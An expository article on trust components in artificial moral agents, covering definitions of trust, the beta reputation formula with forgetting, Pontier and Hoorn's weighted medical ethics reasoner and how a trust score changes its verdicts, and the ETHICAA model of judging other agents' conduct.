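# Trust models in artificial moral agents that learn from experience

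## Moral decision systems, trust scores and learning from outcomes

An artificial moral agent is a machine or program that chooses between actions partly on moral grounds. Examples include a care robot that weighs a patient's refusal of a pill against the patient's health, and a trading program that will not lie to close a deal. The agent's moral decision system is software that ranks the available actions by moral criteria, or removes some of them, before the rest of the agent picks one. Some designs add a trust component, which estimates how far the agent should rely on a given party and updates the estimate with experience.

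Trust scores are added because a moral decision system can apply good principles to bad information and still do harm. For example, it can contain a rule against giving a patient a drug she is allergic to, but the agent usually learns about her allergies from somebody else, who can be wrong, careless or lying.

### How earlier systems learned

In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Kuipers matches the main schools of moral philosophy with suitable kinds of software. Deontology, the ethics of duties, fits rules and constraints, which programs handle easily. Virtue ethics, which takes exemplary people as its guide, fits case-based reasoning, in which a program retrieves a similar past case, including the action taken and its result, and adapts it to the present situation. Utilitarianism ranks actions by the good they produce for everyone. Its closest computational counterpart is game theory, although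 players there ordinarily maximise only their own payoffs.

A system of fixed rules need not learn. Its designers write in the principles, and a medical reasoner built this way would apply them in the same way however many patients it had seen. Anyone can read the rules, which is an advantage, but the designers must foresee every case. Kuipers cites Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a reminder that even a plain duty such as "do not injure a human being" becomes ambiguous in practice.

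Other researchers had the system learn from verdicts. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on labelled moral cases. The network takes in a case coded as numbers and outputs a verdict, and during training an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly whenever the verdict differs from the label. Nobody writes a moral principle into it. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson also started from experts' verdicts, but their software turned them into rules, which a person can inspect and dispute in a way that isn't possible with network weights. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes a learner similar to Guarini's. It would take data on how people typically behave, learn to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, and then predict behaviour consistent with the training set in new situations.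 This is a modest standard, because if people typically behave badly in some respect, the agent will learn that too.

In these designs, someone judges the cases and the system learns to match those judgments. An agent that learns from outcomes instead acts first and gets the evidence afterwards. Basic versions of learning from judgments give every judgment the same weight, so a careless judge counts as much as a careful one. A trust component is one way to tell them apart.

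### What trust means

Two standard definitions of trust come from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness of one party (the trustor) to be vulnerable to the actions of another (the trustee), expecting that the trustee will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee. Denise Rousseau and colleagues (1998), whose definition Kuipers adopts, define trust as a psychological state, the intention to "accept vulnerability based on positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour.

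Mayer and colleagues trace a party's perceived trustworthiness to three factors. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is goodwill towards the trustor, and integrity is adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable. People often have one of these without another, as when a brilliant surgeon is indifferent to her patients.

The article spends much of its effort distinguishing trust from related concepts such as predictability and cooperation, which matters to anyone who wants to compute trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, and for that reason nobody brings him any. A program that scored people by how well it could forecast their behaviour would rate this boss highly, so a trust score has to count good outcomes and not merely expected ones. Cooperation is also a poor proxy for trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she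 distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for crossing her. If the manager left, their record of cooperation would be a poor guide to how he would treat her.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust, which they treat as a willingness to take a risk, from actually taking the risk. An artificial agent can therefore hold one estimate of an informant and still act differently when the stakes differ, following his directions to the canteen but checking the drug dose he gives. They also note that people vary in their propensity to trust, a stable trait that determines how much they trust a stranger before they have any data about him. Software likewise needs a starting level of trust for new parties, because they have no record.

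Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who worked on software agents, defined trust as a disposition to delegate a task, based on beliefs about the other party's competence and willingness. Their definition has much in common with the one by Mayer and colleagues, but involves less psychology. A program can store such a belief as a number and delegate the task only if the number is above a threshold, though whether this counts as trust is a separate question.

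### Can a machine trust, or only rely?

To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that they will perform, whatever their motives. Many philosophers hold that trust is more than this. The best-known test, from Annette Baier, is that someone who trusted can be betrayed when things go wrong, whereas someone who merely relied is only let down. Muntean (2019), in *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study*, repeats an example from Katherine Hawley. I can trust you with my vase, but I only rely on the shelf to hold it. If you break the vase, I may feel betrayed and want an apology, which I wouldn't want from the shelf. Muntean also quotes Karen Jones, who concludes that we can trust only things that have wills, but she counts firms and government bodies among them.

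Most of this dispute concerns human trust in machines. A trust component raises the converse case, artificial trust, in which the machine is the trustor, and Baier's test is harder for the machine to pass. When an informant turns out to have lied, the component lowers the informant's trust score by the same amount as it would for an honest mistake, unless a designer has separated the two, and nothing in the machine has been wronged. Baier's account of trusting, which Buechner (2013) reports in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, raises a deeper difficulty. On this account, the trustor hands over something she cares about and leaves the trustee discretion in looking after it, because nobody could list in advance everything that proper care might require. A machine that cares about nothing therefore has nothing to entrust, which seems the strongest case for saying that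 machines only rely on others rather than trust them.

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani built a model of trust meant to admit machines on either side of the relation. In their model A trusts B to do something when five conditions hold:

- A has a normative expectation that B will do it.
- B is responsible for doing it.
- A is disposed to expect B to do it responsibly.
- A's expectation can turn out to be mistaken.
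- Once all this is in place, A develops a disposition to trust B.

The first condition matters most. A normative expectation differs from a prediction because A expects the action *of* B and may resent B for failing without an excuse. A person can expect punctuality of someone who is habitually late while correctly predicting that he will be late.

Buechner and Tavani use Margaret Urban Walker's idea of default trust to explain how a program could hold such an expectation or be held to one. Passengers on a subway platform have never met, yet each expects the others to leave room near the edge, because everyone knows what is normal there and what people owe each other. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020) extends this to financial transactions over the Internet, where programs deal with people and with other programs under shared rules. It argues that people in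 a zone of default trust hold normative expectations towards generic participants they do not know, and that these participants can include programs. This is its reply to the objection that we expect software to work only in the way we expect dough to rise, and that it makes no sense to resent dough. Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, replaces the yes-or-no question with four levels of trust, which correspond loosely to James Moor's four levels of ethical agent. The levels vary with the machine's autonomy, the risk that the human bears, and whether the two deal with each other directly.

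The reply is somewhat convincing when the machine is the trustee, because people already hold airlines and other institutions, which are not persons either, to norms without picturing an individual behind them. It is less convincing when the machine is the trustor. The 2020 revision adds that whoever trusts others must also trust itself, and argues that this requires a substantial self (something over and above a series of connected mental states). It leaves to another paper the question of how an artificial agent could trust without such a self. *Keep Trusting* takes a middle position, that human trust in AI systems shares a conceptual core with trust between people but remains a distinct notion.

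For a designer, the word "trust" matters less than the argument suggests. A trust component computes a basis for reliance, which can be useful even if Baier is right. The danger is that someone reads the number as a judgment of character. A courier robot that scores 0.95 for punctual delivery has shown ability but not benevolence or integrity, and it may lack both.

### Ethics as a support for trust

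Kuipers gives a reason to put trust near the centre of machine ethics. He sees a society's ethics as evolved cultural knowledge that, among other things, teaches members how to be trustworthy and how to recognise trustworthiness in others. Trust makes cooperation possible, and cooperation produces resources that let a society survive threats a poorer one would not. Trust in social norms also saves effort. Driving would be impractical if drivers had to consider whether each oncoming car might swerve.

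The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates Kuipers's concern about agents that maximise utility without accounting for trust. The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves four years. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves three. Testifying saves a prisoner one year whatever the partner does, so two "rational" prisoners both testify and serve six years in total, instead of the two they would have served by staying silent. The arithmetic is right, but Kuipers objects to leaving trust out of the utility measure, because an agent that maximises such a measure will deliberately exploit a cooperative partner, and people who have been exploited are slower to cooperate with anyone.

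Kuipers bases the chain from ethics to prosperity on other people's research and does not test it himself. His most systematic evidence comes from Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. The records almost always mentioned these behaviours and uniformly treated them as good. This supports a link between morality and cooperation but does not show that trust connects them. Mayer and colleagues deny that cooperation always needs trust, since a threat of punishment can also produce it. Kuipers accepts this for coerced cooperation and claims that trust is needed only where partners cooperate voluntarily and could exploit each other.

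Like the philosopher Allen Buchanan, Kuipers also declines to say that ethics is only a device for cooperation. Critics of that stronger claim point to moral rules about sexual practices or the treatment of the dead, which are hard to explain as aids to cooperation. Kuipers acknowledges that norms of dress, speech and manners feed discrimination, because they signal membership of a group and people presume that members are more trustworthy than outsiders. A trust component that learned from the same signals could pick up the same prejudice.

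### The simplest trust score

A trust score is the number that a trust component stores for one party in one kind of task. The simplest version needs only two counts, *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones.

Suppose that the party performs well with some fixed but unknown probability *p*, independently on each occasion. Before any evidence comes in, the agent treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. The probability of a particular record with *r* good and *s* bad outcomes is *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s*. By Bayes's rule, the agent's belief about *p* after seeing the record is then proportional to that same expression, which makes it a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. The trust score is the average of *p* under this belief:

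E[*p*] = ∫ *p*^(*r*+1) (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and for whole numbers *a* and *b* the integral of *p*^*a* (1 − *p*)^*b* over that range is *a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!. Substituting gives

E[*p*] = [(*r* + 1)! *s*! / (*r* + *s* + 2)!] × [(*r* + *s* + 1)! / (*r*! *s*!)] = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) builds a reputation system for online commerce on this formula. In its example, a process with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 8/10, or 0.8. This is the average value of *p*. The paper calls it the most likely value, which is a small slip, since the curve peaks at 7/8.

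A party with no record scores 1/2 because the uniform prior acts like one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. The prior plays the role that propensity to trust plays in people. A more suspicious designer could add more imaginary bad outcomes.

If one informant has been right 8 times and wrong twice, and another has been right 80 times and wrong 20 times, both have been right 80% of the time. But the formula gives the short record 9/12 = 0.75 and the long one 81/102 ≈ 0.79, because the two imaginary outcomes have more effect on a record of ten real outcomes than on one of a hundred. The scores are close, but the evidence for the second is much firmer. The standard deviation of the belief about *p*, a measure of its spread, is about 0.12 for the short record and 0.04 for the long one. If the agent needs an informant who is right at least 60% of the time, the chance that the informant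 falls short is about 12% for the short record and under one in ten thousand for the long one. One more error would lower the first score from 0.75 to 0.69, but the second only from 0.794 to 0.786.

A trust component should store both counts and not just the score, because the score alone doesn't show how many cases it is based on. A newcomer who has been right three times out of three scores 4/5 = 0.80, which is higher than the score of the informant with a hundred cases. An agent that simply picks the highest score will keep handing decisions to newcomers who have been right a few times by luck.

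Jøsang and Ismail let a half-satisfactory transaction add 0.5 to each count, and they let feedback on valuable transactions carry more weight than feedback on trivial ones. An attempted fraud on the auction site eBay shows why weight matters. Three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805, and two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making honest sales. The ratings recorded their past behaviour accurately but were a poor forecast because the men did not have a fixed *p*. They behaved well so that people would believe them when cheating was profitable. Choosing a different prior would not solve this problem, but weighting feedback by value helps against a cheat who builds his record on trivial sales. Giving less weight to praise from parties with poor records, which Jøsang and Ismail also provide for, helps too.

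### Forgetting old evidence

Parties also change without any cunning. Sensors wear out, staff leave, a careless informant learns to check. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the trust component multiplies both counts by λ:

*r* ← λ*r* + (1 if the outcome is good, otherwise 0)

*s* ← λ*s* + (1 if the outcome is bad, otherwise 0)

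With λ = 1 the agent forgets nothing, while with λ = 0.9 an outcome loses a tenth of its remaining weight each time a new one arrives. If a party performs well 25 times in a row and then fails every time, its score drops below one half after 26 failures with λ = 1, but after only seven with λ = 0.9.

With forgetting, the agent can never become very sure of anybody. At λ = 0.9 the two counts together cannot exceed 10, however long the history, so the trust score for an unbroken run of successes levels off at 11/12, or about 0.92. The agent is never much surer of any party than it would be from the short record above. Forgetting also discounts outcomes regardless of their moral gravity. Twenty-two outcomes after a party caused a serious injury, the injury counts for less than a tenth as much as a punctual delivery that has just been recorded. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to give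 grave harms a larger weight or exempt them from forgetting.

At λ = 0, the score depends only on the latest outcome. If the agent cooperates whenever the score is at least one half, it cooperates with a stranger (1/2), continues after a good outcome (2/3) and stops after a bad one (1/3). This is TIT-FOR-TAT, which won two successive tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as Kuipers recounts. A very short memory can therefore work well in some settings, but it is poorly suited to judging an informant who is right nine times in ten, because the agent would stop trusting the informant after every mistake.

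### The learning loop

An agent with a trust score can learn from outcomes. It acts, observes the outcome, judges whether it was good or bad, and updates the score, which it uses the next time it acts.

A robot that serves meals in a care home might use a kitchen program for information on which residents cannot eat nuts. The robot's designers let it act on this information without checking once its trust score for the program reaches 0.9. Until then, it must ask a nurse. The score starts at 0.5, so the robot asks. Each time the nurse confirms the program's information, the robot records a good outcome, and after eight of these the score is 9/10 and the robot stops asking. Then a resident falls ill after a meal that the program had cleared. The score drops to 9/11, about 0.82, and the robot starts asking the nurse again. It will need nine more confirmations in a row before it relies on the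 program alone again.

Most of the difficulty in the loop lies in deciding what counts as a bad outcome and whose fault it was. The resident may have fallen ill from something else, or the program may have been right and the cook wrong. Moral feedback, a verdict from a person or another program that an action was right or wrong, can help, but the agent must then decide how far to trust whoever gave it. What the agent observes also depends on what it does. Once the robot stops asking the nurse, it no longer hears about errors that do no visible harm, so its record improves partly because fewer errors are detected. Conversely, an agent that stops dealing with a distrusted party gathers no further evidence about it, so the low score does not change, whether or not it is deserved.

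Which outcomes count also depends on what the score rates. A score for other agents is based on what they did, such as keeping an agreement or harming someone. A score for sources, the informants and teachers whose word the agent acts on, is based on whether their statements and advice proved right. A truthful source may behave badly in other ways, so the two scores should have separate records. Trust can also apply to people's approval. A machine may treat signs that people are pleased with it, or trust it, as evidence that it acted well. It then needs to estimate how reliable that evidence is, since people approve of flattery and object to bad news.

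Finally, an agent can keep a trust score for itself. Muntean argues that a trustworthy agent, human or artificial, should be able to estimate its confidence in its own decisions and detect errors in its own model of the world, and notes that this matters most when no outside feedback is available. The agent can apply the beta formula to itself as it would to any other party, counting the times its judgment proved right and wrong, and hand the decision to a person when its score is too low. But because the agent is assessing itself, if it judges outcomes badly, it will also misjudge how reliable its judgment has been.

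## A medical ethics reasoner and where trust could enter it

An agent needs a way to make moral decisions before its trust in informants can affect them. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, describe a simple method for medicine. Their program has no trust component and does not learn from outcomes, but its calculation is short enough to do by hand, so it is easy to see how a trust score would change it.

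The program handles only cases in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Pontier and Hoorn chose medicine because people agree more about correct behaviour there than in most fields, and because health is a defensible goal, whereas an agent in business or law may serve greed or a guilty client.

### How the reasoner scores an action

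The reasoner has three moral goals, which are standard duties in medical ethics. Autonomy means respecting the patient's own decision, non-maleficence means not harming him, and beneficence means doing him good. Lists of these duties usually also include justice, but the cases that Pontier and Hoorn wanted to reproduce don't depend on it.

For each action, the program holds three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each goal. A positive number means that the action serves the goal, and a negative number means that it works against it. The program multiplies each number by the weight of its goal and adds up the results:

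Morality(action) = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

The order of the weights comes from a consensus in medical ethics, as Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson describe it. Under this consensus, a health care worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the patient is not fully capable of deciding for himself and the refusal would either hurt him or deprive him of a large benefit. Pontier and Hoorn infer that autonomy comes first. They put non-maleficence above beneficence because any harm can justify a challenge, while the loss of a benefit has to be severe. They do not explain how they arrived at the exact figures of 0.74 and 0.52.

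The program also adds 2 to an action's score if the action fully serves autonomy, with a value of exactly 1. This bonus is meant to ensure that nobody questions the decision of a fully autonomous patient.

In the first two test cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. The first patient refuses out of an irrational fear of medicines, perhaps because a relative died shortly after taking one. His decision is only partly autonomous, so accepting it scores 0.5 for autonomy, and −1 for each of the other goals because he will probably die. Trying again to change his mind scores −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other goals.

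Accepting: 0.5 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.76

Trying again: −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76

The program therefore recommends trying again. The second patient refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs, which makes his decision fully autonomous. Accepting his refusal now scores 1 for autonomy, and nothing else changes.

Accepting: 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 + 2 = 1.74

Trying again: −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76

The program recommends accepting the refusal, although the patient will probably die. Without the bonus, accepting would score −0.26 and the program would recommend trying again, as it did for the frightened patient.

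### The six cases

Pontier and Hoorn took six cases and their correct answers from *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book on medical decision making by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The table gives the scores calculated from the formula. Several of the scores printed in the paper differ slightly (in the last case, for example, the paper has ±0.04 where the weights give ±0.02), but the differences don't change any verdict. In every case, trying again has a value of −0.5 for autonomy, and its values for the other two goals are the opposite of those for accepting.

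| Treatment refused, and why | Autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence of accepting | Score for accepting | Score for trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.5, −1, −1 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | 1, −1, −1 | 1.74 | 0.76 |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 2.37 | 0.13 |
| Drug that eases the symptoms of a passing virus, false rumours about its safety | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
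| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, conviction that he has no cancer | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, resignation that his doctor puts down to depression | 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The action with the higher score is the one that Buchanan and Brock endorse in all six cases.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Pontier and Hoorn adjusted the reasoner to fit the cases. They say they had to add the bonus rule to satisfy the experts in the second case. They also report that Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, had already objected that fixed weights cannot express how moral duties relate to each other. The six cases support this objection. If autonomy has a weight of 1, and non-maleficence and beneficence have weights *n* and *b*, then trying again wins in the chemotherapy case only if *n* + *b* is more than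 1. In the case where a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic for religious reasons, accepting the refusal wins without the bonus only if *n* + *b* is less than 0.75. No pair of weights meets both conditions, so the weighted sum needed some exception.

With the bonus in place, too many weights work. Any *b* between 0.5 and 1 reproduces all six verdicts, provided that *n* + *b* lies between 1 and 1.75. Even swapping the two weights, so that beneficence gets 0.74 and non-maleficence 0.52, matches the experts every time. The test therefore provides no evidence for treating harm as worse than lost benefit, which was the reason for giving the two goals different weights.

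The program gives the wrong answer in a seventh case, which is not in the paper. Suppose that a patient's refusal is only partly autonomous (0.5) and will do him moderate harm (−0.5), with no benefit at stake either way. Under the consensus that Pontier and Hoorn start from, any harm is enough reason to challenge such a refusal. But accepting it scores 0.5 − 0.37 = 0.13 and challenging it scores −0.13, so the program would accept it.

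People also make most of the moral judgments before the program starts. Both the values and the correct answers come from Buchanan and Brock's analysis of the cases, so experts have already decided that the frightened patient is not fully autonomous and that the religious one is. Pontier and Hoorn question the second judgment themselves. One textbook definition requires a fully autonomous decision to be free of outside pressure, and they point out that a religious leader may be pressuring that patient. If so, his autonomy value drops to 0.5 and his case becomes identical to the frightened patient's. They also note that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same three values as the religious patient's case, yet many countries forbid active euthanasia.

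So the six matches show that the formula can encode a set of expert verdicts when it is given the experts' own reading of each patient, but not how well it would do on new patients or with information from anyone else.

### Fitting the parameters to data

A later version of the system was tested better, though the test was of something else. In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues add emotion and personality to the reasoner. The morality score becomes one of three terms in a weighted sum, along with the action's usefulness for the agent's own goals and its expected effect on the agent's emotional state. They also split autonomy into freedom from interference and the ability to make a considered choice, and multiply the two values. The designers therefore have more parameters to set, and in one study they set some of them from data.

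In that study, 153 people read four scenarios and estimated how likely they were to make the criminal choice in each. They also rated how risky the choice seemed and how bad it would make them feel, and took a personality test for honesty and humility. The researchers paired each participant with a simulated agent and based the weight of morality in the agent's decisions on the participant's honesty and humility. They tuned the parameters to fit half of the sample and used the same settings to predict the choices of the other half. The full model predicted these choices better than versions with only the moral, the rational or the emotional part. The researchers describe the prediction error as relatively low but give no figure.

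Holding back half of the sample makes this a fairer test than the six medical cases, because a model with more parameters will nearly always fit the data used to tune it. But the agents were tuned to match what people say they would do, including committing crimes. An agent that fitted this data perfectly would model human wrongdoing accurately, which is useful to a criminologist but doesn't show how a care robot should behave. The agents also don't learn from experience in the sense that matters here, because the researchers tuned the parameters before the agents made any decisions and did not revise them afterwards.

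### Learning what a patient likes

The 2012 paper included a plan for learning from experience. Pontier and Hoorn designed their reasoner so that it could be connected to Silicon Coppélia, a program that simulates how an agent comes to feel involved with, or distant from, the person it is dealing with. They write that Silicon Coppélia can learn an individual patient's preferences through a feedback loop, and they hoped to use it to personalise care. The moral score would still be decisive in a system that advises doctors, but in a companion robot it might be one motive among several.

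*Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*, by Hoorn, Baier and colleagues, is the fullest account of the program and makes more modest claims about learning. It describes a system that runs forward from input to action. The only feedback is that an action changes the situation, which changes the system's next input. The user sets the goals, and the system has no learning mechanism to change them. The paper suggests learning the model's parameters from data in future research.

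Even if the feedback loop worked as planned, a robot could not learn from it whom to believe. A record of preferences contains what a patient chose or enjoyed, such as taking his pills after breakfast or being left alone in the afternoon. A robot could know these preferences perfectly and still not know whether a nurse has correctly explained the patient's refusal. When Hoorn and colleagues mention trust, they mean the user's trust in the robot, as when a user confides in a robot because she assumes that it won't gossip.

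### Adding a trust score

The reasoner needs somebody to tell it how autonomous a refusal is, and on a hospital ward this will not be a pair of ethicists who have written up the case. The obvious way of adding a trust score for this informant to the formula goes badly wrong, as a constructed example shows. (The example is hypothetical and does not come from Pontier and Hoorn.)

A robot that uses the 2012 formula is caring for a patient who refuses the life-saving antibiotic. The hospital chaplain tells the robot that the refusal rests on long-standing religious belief and is fully autonomous. The chaplain has been right about such things all 18 times before, so the beta formula gives him a trust score of 19/20, or 0.95. The robot treats this as a 95% chance that he is right again. If he is wrong, the patient is merely frightened and the autonomy value of accepting the refusal is 0.5.

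The obvious approach is to average the belief first and then score the actions. The autonomy value of accepting is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

This looks like a sensible figure, very close to full autonomy. But the bonus rule requires a value of exactly 1, so it no longer fires, and accepting scores

0.975 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.285

Trying again still scores 0.76, so the robot presses the patient even though it estimates a 95% chance that nobody should question the refusal.

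More evidence about the chaplain would not help, because a beta trust score never quite reaches 1. Even if the chaplain had been right a million times out of a million, accepting would still score slightly less than −0.26.

The alternative is to score the actions under each possibility and average the results. Accepting scores 1.74 if the chaplain is right, as it did for the religious patient, and −0.76 if he is wrong, as it did for the frightened patient.

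0.95 × 1.74 + 0.05 × (−0.76) ≈ 1.62

Trying again scores 0.76 in both cases, so the robot accepts the refusal. For a trust score *t*, the averaged score for accepting is 2.5*t* − 0.76, which is higher than 0.76 when *t* is above about 0.61.

With the same informant and moral weights, the two methods give opposite recommendations at every trust score between 0.61 and 1. Raising the chaplain's score from 0.65 to 0.99 changes neither recommendation, but switching methods changes what happens to the patient. Where trust enters the calculation can therefore matter more than its exact value, and a designer who focused only on estimating the score would miss the more important choice here.

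The bonus rule causes the whole difference. In a plain weighted sum, averaging before or after scoring gives the same answer, so without the bonus both methods would score accepting at −0.285. With a rule that switches on at a threshold, the two answers can differ, because a small doubt about the input can remove the whole bonus. Many moral rules have such a threshold, including any absolute prohibition that applies only once some condition is certain.

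The error of averaging the belief first also changes the recommendation only for patients whom the source calls fully autonomous, who are the patients the rule is supposed to protect. If the chaplain had said that the patient was merely frightened, both methods would have recommended trying again, despite the 5% chance that he was wrong.

A designer could easily repeat the mistake in Hoorn and colleagues' formalisation. There, the agent multiplies its assessment of each observed feature by the feature's weight, which may reflect how strong the signal was, how often the agent saw the feature, or a judgment of probability. The weight could naturally also reflect the reliability of whoever reported the feature. But if the program passed the weighted assessment on to the moral reasoner, an autonomy value of 1 from a source trusted at 0.95 would become 0.95, and the bonus would be lost again.

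### Is averaging the verdicts right?

The method that presses the patient will have the robot keep trying to persuade him for as long as he refuses, because after each refusal the autonomy value is still less than 1 and the calculation gives the same result. One could still argue that any doubt justifies one more conversation, since the robot would only be trying to persuade the patient, not forcing treatment on him, and an unwelcome conversation is a small harm compared with a death caused by a misunderstanding.

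Averaging the verdicts avoids this, but the resulting threshold of 0.61 is hard to justify. A single correct report raises a stranger's trust score to 2/3, so a robot using this method would accept a refusal that will probably kill the patient, even when the person reporting it has been right only once.

The threshold is so low because the bonus is large, and Pontier and Hoorn had no reason to choose its size carefully. When the inputs are certain, any bonus above 1.02 gives the right answer in the second case, and none of the other five cases needs a bonus at all. When the inputs are uncertain, the size matters a great deal, because accepting wins when the trust score is more than 1.52 / (0.5 + *B*), where *B* is the bonus. A bonus of 1.1 puts the threshold at 0.95, and a bonus of 5 puts it at about 0.28. All of these versions would agree with Buchanan and Brock on the six cases. To choose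 between them, somebody has to decide how bad it is to keep pressing a patient who has made up his mind, compared with letting a frightened one die. The original test didn't require that decision because it contained no uncertainty.

A designer could instead relax the bonus rule so that it applies at an autonomy value of, say, 0.9. In the example, any informant trusted at 0.8 or more would then be enough. This threshold is easier to read and argue about than one implied by the size of a bonus, but the recommendation still changes when the trust score moves from 0.79 to 0.80.

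The reasoner also lacks a third action, which is to find out more before acting. Suppose the robot could ask a psychiatrist who always knows whether a refusal is fully autonomous. It would then accept the refusal if it is (a score of 1.74) and try again if it isn't (0.76). With the chaplain trusted at 0.95, asking first raises the expected score from about 1.62 to 1.69, a gain that hardly justifies taking up a psychiatrist's time. With a trust score of 0.61, asking first raises the expected score from about 0.77 to 1.36. The exact trust score does matter for this decision, because the robot can use it to decide when to rely on its informant and when to ask somebody else.

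## Agents that trust others according to their moral conduct

The chaplain in the last example earned his trust score by being right about patients. An agent can also score others on their conduct, relying more on those whose actions meet its own moral standards. This score could help it decide who should carry out a task or see private data, regardless of what the candidates say about themselves.

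### A plan from 2008

In 2008, Lim, Stocker and Larkin proposed a Computational Model of Ethical Trust in *Review of Trust and Machine Ethics Research*. They describe ethical trust as reasoning in which an agent considers others morally and accepts some risk, perhaps through a "leap of faith", to reach a moral decision. They wanted to simulate how individuals' moral judgments lead, though not always, to actions, and how those actions become group norms.

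The model has two tiers, one for individual reasoning and one for collective norms. In the individual tier, a neural network sorts ethical cases into groups, much as Guarini's network learned verdicts on moral cases. Other components derive rules from the sorted cases and use them to look for an answer that is socially acceptable, convenient and wise.

In the collective tier, agents act on their judgments and copy one another's conduct. The idea comes from mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. Norms emerge from the copying, and the burden of monitoring them and punishing violators feeds back into the system.

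Lim and colleagues were still prototyping the project when the paper came out. They had not yet gathered their ethical cases, had no simulation results and gave no rule for raising or lowering trust. A rule alone would not have been enough, because none of the components they describe records how a particular party has behaved. Sanctions may make cheating rarer in the group, but they don't help an agent remember which merchant cheated it.

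### How an ETHICAA agent judges an action

ETHICAA, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents, later built a model that keeps such a record. The model starts from a procedure for moral judgment that Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier presented in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2016). They designed it so that an agent could judge both its own actions and those of others. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that even an agent with perfect ethics needs to judge others, because it will have to work with them.

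The procedure runs inside a belief-desire-intention agent, a common type of program that stores information it treats as true (beliefs), goals (desires) and chosen actions (intentions). The agent first forms beliefs and desires from the state of the world. It then lists the actions that would satisfy a desire and the actions it can perform.

Next, the agent applies its moral values and moral rules, which Cointe and colleagues call a theory of the good. Each value has a description of the actions that support it. For instance, giving to a poor agent supports generosity. A moral rule rates an action or a value in a given situation, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good".

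Moral rules can conflict with each other, with the agent's desires and with what it is able to do, so the agent also has a theory of the right, a ranked list of ethical principles for resolving these conflicts. For example, the theory of the right may let a starving orphan take an apple from a supermarket even if stealing is bad according to the theory of the good. Each principle returns yes or no for each action. The agent chooses the actions that satisfy its highest-ranked principle and uses the lower ones to break ties.

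Cointe and colleagues illustrate the ranking with an old puzzle about lying. An agent is hiding a fugitive when a killer comes to the door, asks where the fugitive is and threatens the agent. The agent can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Its highest-ranked principle is the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a bad side effect if the harm is neither intended nor the means to the good result. In their example, telling the truth and refusing both satisfy this doctrine, but lying does not. The next principle forbids breaking any moral rule, and only refusing satisfies it, so the agent refuses. Without this second principle, telling the killer where the fugitive is would be as rightful as refusing. It is debatable whether the doctrine permits telling him, and the result depends on how a designer codes the doctrine.

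### Judging Little John

In the main demonstration, an agent called Robin Hood can give money to others, steal from them, tax them, court them or wait. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich, and he has a moral rule favouring generosity to the poor. He believes that Paul is the only poor agent and that Peter is rich. The table gives the verdicts of his three highest-ranked principles on some of his options.

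| Robin's option | Possible, desired and moral | Possible, moral and not undesired | Possible, desired and not immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | no | yes | no |
| Steal from Prince John | no | no | yes |
| Court Marian | no | no | yes |
| Give to Peter | no | no | no |
| Wait | no | no | no |

No option satisfies the highest principle, since Robin has no desire to give his money away. Only giving to Paul satisfies the next one, so it is the only rightful action.

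Little John then gives money to Peter. Robin judges him unethical because this isn't among the actions Robin considers rightful. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin keeps his own moral rules and principles but repeats the procedure with Little John's beliefs, giving to Peter becomes the rightful action, and Robin judges Little John ethical.

The same substitution can also count against someone. Suppose that Little John, with the same mistaken beliefs, had given the money to Paul. Robin would have approved at first, because he would have done the same. But Little John would have believed he was giving money to a rich man and leaving a poor one with nothing.

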